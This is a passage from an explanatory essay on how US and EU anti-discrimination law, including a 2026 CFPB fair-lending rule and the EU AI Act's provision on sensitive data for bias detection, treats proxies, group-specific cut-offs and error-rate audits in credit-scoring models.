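A mortgage lender still faces disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. According to LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the new rule is likely to matter most for credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some small-business credit, which the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover. A bank could therefore use the same score for a mortgage and a credit card and face a federal disparate-impact claim over only the mortgage.

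State law fills part of the gap. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. The 14 attorneys general write that disparate-impact protections remain enforceable, and that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress. Their guidance creates no new duties, but in it they warn lenders that their states intend to keep bringing cases.

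States are the main regulators of insurance, and some have written rules about outside data and proxies. A 2021 Colorado law restricts insurers' use of external consumer data and predictive models that correlate with race or another protected characteristic. The law treats this use as unfair if it produces a disproportionately negative outcome for a group, beyond what the underlying insurance risk would justify. In 2023 the state's insurance regulator drafted a rule that would have required life insurers to test for this by inferring race from names and addresses. New York's insurance regulator told insurers in 2024 that they should be able to show that their external data don't serve as proxies for protected classes in a way that leads to unlawful discrimination.

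Colorado's standard compares a group's outcomes with its risk, so it is closer to calibration than to equalized odds. In Washington, DC, Black customers of car insurers paid more on average but less per dollar of claims. Those insurers might do well under such a test even if they charged careful Black drivers more than equally careful white drivers.

### When a proxy is disparate treatment

The CFPB's rule keeps one kind of liability for proxies. Under its commentary, a neutral criterion is still unlawful if a lender chose or applied it as a stand-in for race, sex or another protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people on that ground. A bank that lends only in mostly white zip codes because of who lives there would still break the law. But the lender in the two-zip-code town trained its model only to predict repayment and did not set out to use race, so the CFPB's reading would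 probably allow its 60-point gap in true positive rates.

The case is harder if the lender later learns that zip code predicts repayment only through race, and keeps using it. Knowing about an effect isn't the same as intending it, but a court might infer intent because the lender kept using zip code. Commenters asked the CFPB what statistical evidence would be enough to prove disparate treatment, and the agency left that question to the courts.

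The rule's wording also covers intended advantages. A blind model can equalize error rates by favouring applicants from the south of a town because most of group 1 lives there. A developer who trained a model to do this would be deliberately using address as a proxy for group, so the rule could forbid the correction even though it tolerates accidental proxies.

### Group-specific cut-offs

Group-specific cut-offs are a more obvious problem. Under the CFPB's official commentary, a credit-scoring system may use age, as long as it doesn't count against elderly applicants, but it may not use any other protected characteristic. Hardt and colleagues compared five lending rules, and a single race-blind cut-off is the only one an American lender could clearly use. The post-processing method for equalized odds would be disparate treatment because it takes each applicant's group as an input.

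Until 2026, special purpose credit programmes were a partial exception. They let lenders design credit for a class of people who would otherwise probably not get it, and could require members to share a characteristic such as race. The CFPB's rule now bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility for these programmes.

Federal law restricts employers even more explicitly. Since 1991, it has forbidden them to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that tried to equalize error rates on the aptitude test by hiring a different share of the people who passed from each group would have difficulty defending the practice.

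A correction can be unlawful even if it doesn't apply different rules to different groups. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact suit, but the Court held that it needed strong evidence that it would lose such a suit before it could discard the results.

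The law is less clear about models that use race only in training, for instance in a penalty for unequal error rates. The finished score doesn't use race as a variable, so the CFPB's commentary on variables fits it poorly. But the bureau's objection to deliberately favouring a group through proxies might still apply.

### When a proxy is direct discrimination in Europe

EU law can treat a proxy as the protected characteristic itself. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination. Weerts and colleagues call pregnancy "inextricably linked" to sex and examine the case law to find what makes a link that close.

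British courts, whose approach developed alongside the EU's, require an exact correspondence. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 had to pay while a woman of 61 did not. The policy didn't disadvantage all men, but it met the requirement because everyone it disadvantaged relative to the other sex was a man.

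The Court of Justice is somewhat more flexible about how closely a proxy must match a protected attribute. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, because anyone can have a religion or belief. A ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering, even though the ban would also affect someone wearing a large political badge.

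But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), the court found no such link between country of birth and ethnic origin, since people born in one country can belong to many ethnic groups.

Weerts and colleagues propose that a "but for" test explains these cases. A woman could say that she wouldn't be pregnant but for her sex, and a gay couple in a country without same-sex marriage could say that they would be married but for their sexual orientation. A credit score that rewarded marriage there would discriminate directly against them. On this account, a merely statistical association isn't enough, however strong. The courts have never stated this rule, and Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that the case law is sometimes inconsistent.

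Under their test, the categories "husband" and "wife" in the Adult data are almost certainly inextricable from sex. Birth in Laos is probably not inextricable from race, even though the two match perfectly in that small sample. Zip code would normally fall under indirect discrimination, which a lender can try to justify. A combination of features could also be inextricable from a protected attribute, like school and age in the former boys' school example, but nobody knows how complicated a combination a court would accept.

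A claimant needs both the link (proxy capacity) and the model's use of the feature (proxy use), and the feature must have significantly influenced the unfavourable result. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this limit with a woman who works at a women-only gym and loses her job for stealing from the changing room. She could only have been there because of her sex, but the gym dismissed her for theft.

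Once a claimant proves direct discrimination, the accuracy of the model is generally no defence. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums, even though sex helps predict claims. Equal error rates would be no defence either, because direct discrimination depends on the reason for the treatment. Group-specific cut-offs are therefore risky in Europe, since an applicant who faces the stricter cut-off is treated worse on grounds of a protected characteristic. EU law allows some positive action for disadvantaged groups, but only within narrow limits.

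### What the AI Act lets developers measure

European privacy law gives special protection to data on race or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things. Sex and age aren't on the list, so a company can compare error rates for men and women under the ordinary rules, but it needs a specific legal basis to compare them by ethnic group.

The AI Act of 2024 supplied one, but only for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score credit or screen job applicants. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a broader Article 4a, which came into force on July 27, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It lets both providers, who develop systems, and deployers, who use them, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and it applies to other AI systems as well as high-risk ones. The processing must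 be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent re-use, and strong security protects the data, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or gets access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
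- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The law permits this but doesn't require it for deployers and for systems that aren't high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for and address bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadline for systems in areas such as credit and hiring has moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Providers can use the legal basis in the meantime to prepare.

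The conditions could make it hard to keep error rates equal over time. A lender that deletes its records after fixing a gap would have to justify collecting them again to check whether the gap has returned when it retrains the model. The ban on access by other parties seems to stop a company from giving the data to an outside auditor, who might be more willing than the company to report a problem. Article 4a concerns data protection, so it wouldn't excuse a lender that used ethnic origin to set different cut-offs.

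### The developer's dilemma

An American lender that wants to measure its error rates by race has less guidance. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race, with exceptions that include testing their own compliance. Mortgage lenders have to record it. Congress also required lenders to ask about the owners' race, sex and ethnicity in small-business lending, and a revised CFPB rule covering that data has a compliance date of January 1, 2028. For a credit card or a car loan, the lender would usually have to infer race with a method such as BISG.

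Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still do this to check whether they comply with the law. The bureau declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to advise on other laws. It didn't forbid the practice, but in its constitutional argument it said one harm of disparate-impact liability is that lenders feel compelled to analyse results by group and then change their policies. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a lender is safer not knowing its error rates, even though the lender could still face a disparate-impact claim over its mortgages or in a state court.

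There are serious reasons to restrict the use of protected attributes. A file that lists customers' religion or ethnic origin can leak, and a later owner or government could use it against them. Europe's data protection authorities raised this concern while legislators were debating Article 4a. National Law Review reports that the authorities wanted processing allowed only where strictly necessary and with a clearly limited scope. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the final agreement restored the "strict necessity" standard.

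A lender that collects data for an audit might also use them in its decisions. A rule against asking about race is easy to enforce, but a rejected applicant can hardly check whether a lender that asked ignored the answer. The CFPB treats even a question about marital status with no stated purpose as evidence that the lender may have considered it.

The concern about equal treatment of individuals is strongest when a lender acts on the data. When the lender in the savings example equalized its error rates, some savers in group 0 lost loans that most of them would have repaid, though none of them had caused the difference between the groups. The CFPB also worries that lenders will avoid policies that would widen access to credit overall, because one group might benefit more than another.

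Opponents of the CFPB's rule reply that intent is very hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. A model has no motive, and its developers may not know what its features stand for. The attorneys general add that looking at effects can expose well-disguised deliberate discrimination. EU legislators wrote that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination.

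The equal-treatment argument is a good one against group-specific cut-offs but a weak one against audits, because measuring error rates by race doesn't change the decision anyone receives. Privacy rules can limit how auditors handle the data without preventing audits altogether, since methods such as randomized response can give an auditor reliable totals without revealing any one person's group.

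In practice, measuring a disparity and acting on it are harder to separate. Suppose a lender has two equally accurate blind models and chooses the one with the smaller gap in error rates between racial groups. Applicants of every race then face the same rule, but the lender chose that rule partly for its effect on those groups. Someone who thinks the law should govern how a lender treats each applicant will see nothing wrong with this. However, the CFPB's constitutional objection to policies chosen for their racial outcomes seems to apply here.
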